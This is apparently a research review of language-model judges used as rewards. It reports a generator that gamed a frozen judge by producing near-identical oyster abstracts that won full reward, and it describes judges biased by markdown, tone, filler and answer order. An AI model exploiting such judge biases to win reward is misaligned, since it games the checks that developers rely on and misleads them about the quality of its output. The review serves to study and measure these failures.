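Against Haiku, the reward rose steadily, while the abstracts became less diverse and did not become biomedical. After 2,000 steps, 125 of the 128 abstracts Bou and colleagues inspected were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The two abstracts they print differ in most of their wording, but both describe a 28-day exposure and oysters with a mean shell length of 57.2 mm, and both received the full reward.

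With the retrained judge, the share of biomedical abstracts approached 100%, and the generator had learned the field from the judge's scores alone. Diversity, which Bou and colleagues measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the abstracts' meaning, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

### Why matched features stop earning reward

Bou and colleagues argue that, with a capable judge, this kind of training goes beyond surface features such as length or favourite words. Once the generator matches a surface feature of the real abstracts, that feature no longer separates the two classes, and the judge has to rely on something else.

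The argument follows from how an ideal judge works. With equal numbers of real and generated texts, the best estimate for a text x is

D(x) = real(x) / (real(x) + gen(x))

where real(x) and gen(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated texts. Suppose that 90% of real abstracts report a p-value, compared with 10% of generated ones. Judging by this feature alone, an abstract with a p-value gets 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90, and one without gets 0.10. Once 90% of generated abstracts report a p-value, both kinds get 0.50 and the feature earns nothing. If every generated abstract reported one, an abstract with a p-value would get 0.47 and one without would get 1.00, so overusing the feature would cost reward.

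The same arithmetic discourages collapse onto one theme. If nearly all generated abstracts were about oysters and hardly any real ones were, a retrained judge would soon score oyster abstracts close to zero. A frozen judge cannot adjust its scores this way. Retraining also adds examples that a domain judge's training data usually lack, such as off-topic abstracts that look right.

The judge may be too weak to find the deeper features. Bou and colleagues also tested RAL on tasks with a checkable answer, where there is little room for style. On four-digit multiplication, the generator reached 94.9% accuracy when trained only on the judge's scores, about the same as the 93.8% it reached when trained on exact correctness. On an arithmetic puzzle that required writing code, the best result was 0.718 with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and 0.878 with one of 32 billion. A larger judge therefore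 seems to get further beyond surface features.

A judge that trains only on the latest output may stop detecting earlier tricks, which the generator could then use again. In a further experiment, on abstracts for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, Bou and colleagues also trained the judge at each update on 512 generated abstracts drawn at random from the last 500 batches. The rewards came from a slowly moving average of the judge in training, which smoothed changes in the reward. The judge's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also keeps old outputs in the judge's training, to stabilise the reward.

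In the grant experiment, biomedical researchers saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and mistook the real one for the generated one in 55% of pairs, up from 44% before the generator was trained. Five language models made this mistake in about 35% of pairs, up from at most 4%. After training, only the language models did better than chance at telling the two apart.

### What the abstract experiment leaves open

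The experiment does not show whether retraining removes a format shortcut, because the collapse was in theme and Bou and colleagues' normalisation had already removed line breaks as a cue. The length experiments are more direct evidence about format, but in one of them the judge could use only length and topic.

The comparison with Haiku also changed several things at once. Haiku is a different model from Qwen3-14B, it compared pairs, and it gave a reward of 0 or 1. It also saw only one real abstract at a time, while the retrained judge had learned from thousands. Without a run against a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from retraining.

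The biomedical rate also came from Haiku, with a different prompt. Haiku was an external judge for the RAL generator, so training could not have exploited Haiku's errors directly. Haiku could still have made errors, and Bou and colleagues report no human check of its biomedical labels. For the other generator, Haiku supplied both the reward and the evaluation, yet the reward was high and the biomedical rate was low.

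The difference between the prompts probably explains this. The evaluation judge had to decide whether an abstract was clearly biomedical, and its prompt listed environmental toxicology among the subjects to reject. The reward judge only had to decide which abstract was real, and its prompt mentioned the field in passing. An oyster study full of measurements may look very real, and a reader who counted all animal health as biomedical might accept it. The low biomedical rate therefore depends partly on how "biomedical" is defined, but the generated abstracts collapsed onto one theme under any definition.

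A judge trained this way cannot provide the final domain score. It estimates whether a text is real or generated, and if the generator succeeds completely, the judge's accuracy falls to chance. The evaluator still needs a separate judge, such as the one Bou and colleagues used.

### Format bias in prompted language models

A prompted language model has not trained on the evaluator's examples, so it cannot learn a shortcut from how the evaluator collected them, but it may have learned format preferences elsewhere. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had language models compare chatbots' answers and score them overall and on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation across chatbots between the overall score and each criterion was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Each judge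 gave both the overall score and the style rating, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating.

Editing the top-scoring chatbot's answers gave more direct evidence. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the chatbot's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Feuer and colleagues think developers had already exploited this preference. The benchmark ranked a small model based on Llama 3 above GPT-4, which they attribute to the small model's "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" answers.

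Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, isolated the effect of layout by giving five language models pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
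| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Some of this preference could be reasonable, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. But on a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04 for any judge.

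These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures the effect of putting a single markdown bullet before an answer, and cautions that the result depends on the answer's length.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges, although on tone, length and order rather than markdown. It compared prompted language models with typed decision models, which are mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Swapping the order of two answers produced a bias in all eight decision models but in none of the five prompted models from 2026. Adding filler to the better answer produced a bias in all five of those prompted models but in only three of the decision models. An emotional tone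 affected both kinds of judge. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Two of the decision models were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the prompted judges. When the prompt stated that most people preferred the worse answer, these two changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 6 for the prompted Qwen. This result favours prompting, but the prompted Qwen also wrote a short explanation before its verdict, which may have helped.

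In all of these studies, judges chose the better of two answers, and style can legitimately affect that choice. Layout is less relevant to whether an abstract is biomedical, so format bias may be smaller in a domain score. An evaluator can measure this bias with format counterfactuals.

A prompted judge is therefore probably safer than a trained one when the training data contain a strong format shortcut, but it is not safe as a training target. The oyster abstracts came from optimising against a prompted model. Lukassen and colleagues also found that irrelevant cues often moved a decision model's probability without changing its verdict. For four of the cues, including order and tone, these shifts exceeded 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts for a typical model. A developer who used that probability as a reward would train the generator to produce the cues.

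The two kinds of judge also tend to fail on the same texts. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how strongly each prompt tended to change the verdicts of the decision models and of the 2026 prompted models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95. If this holds for domain judges, scoring optimised text with a second judge of a different kind may repeat the first judge's error. A crossed test set prepared before training cannot rule this out, because it lacks the texts that training will produce. The evaluator should have people label a sample of the generator's final output.
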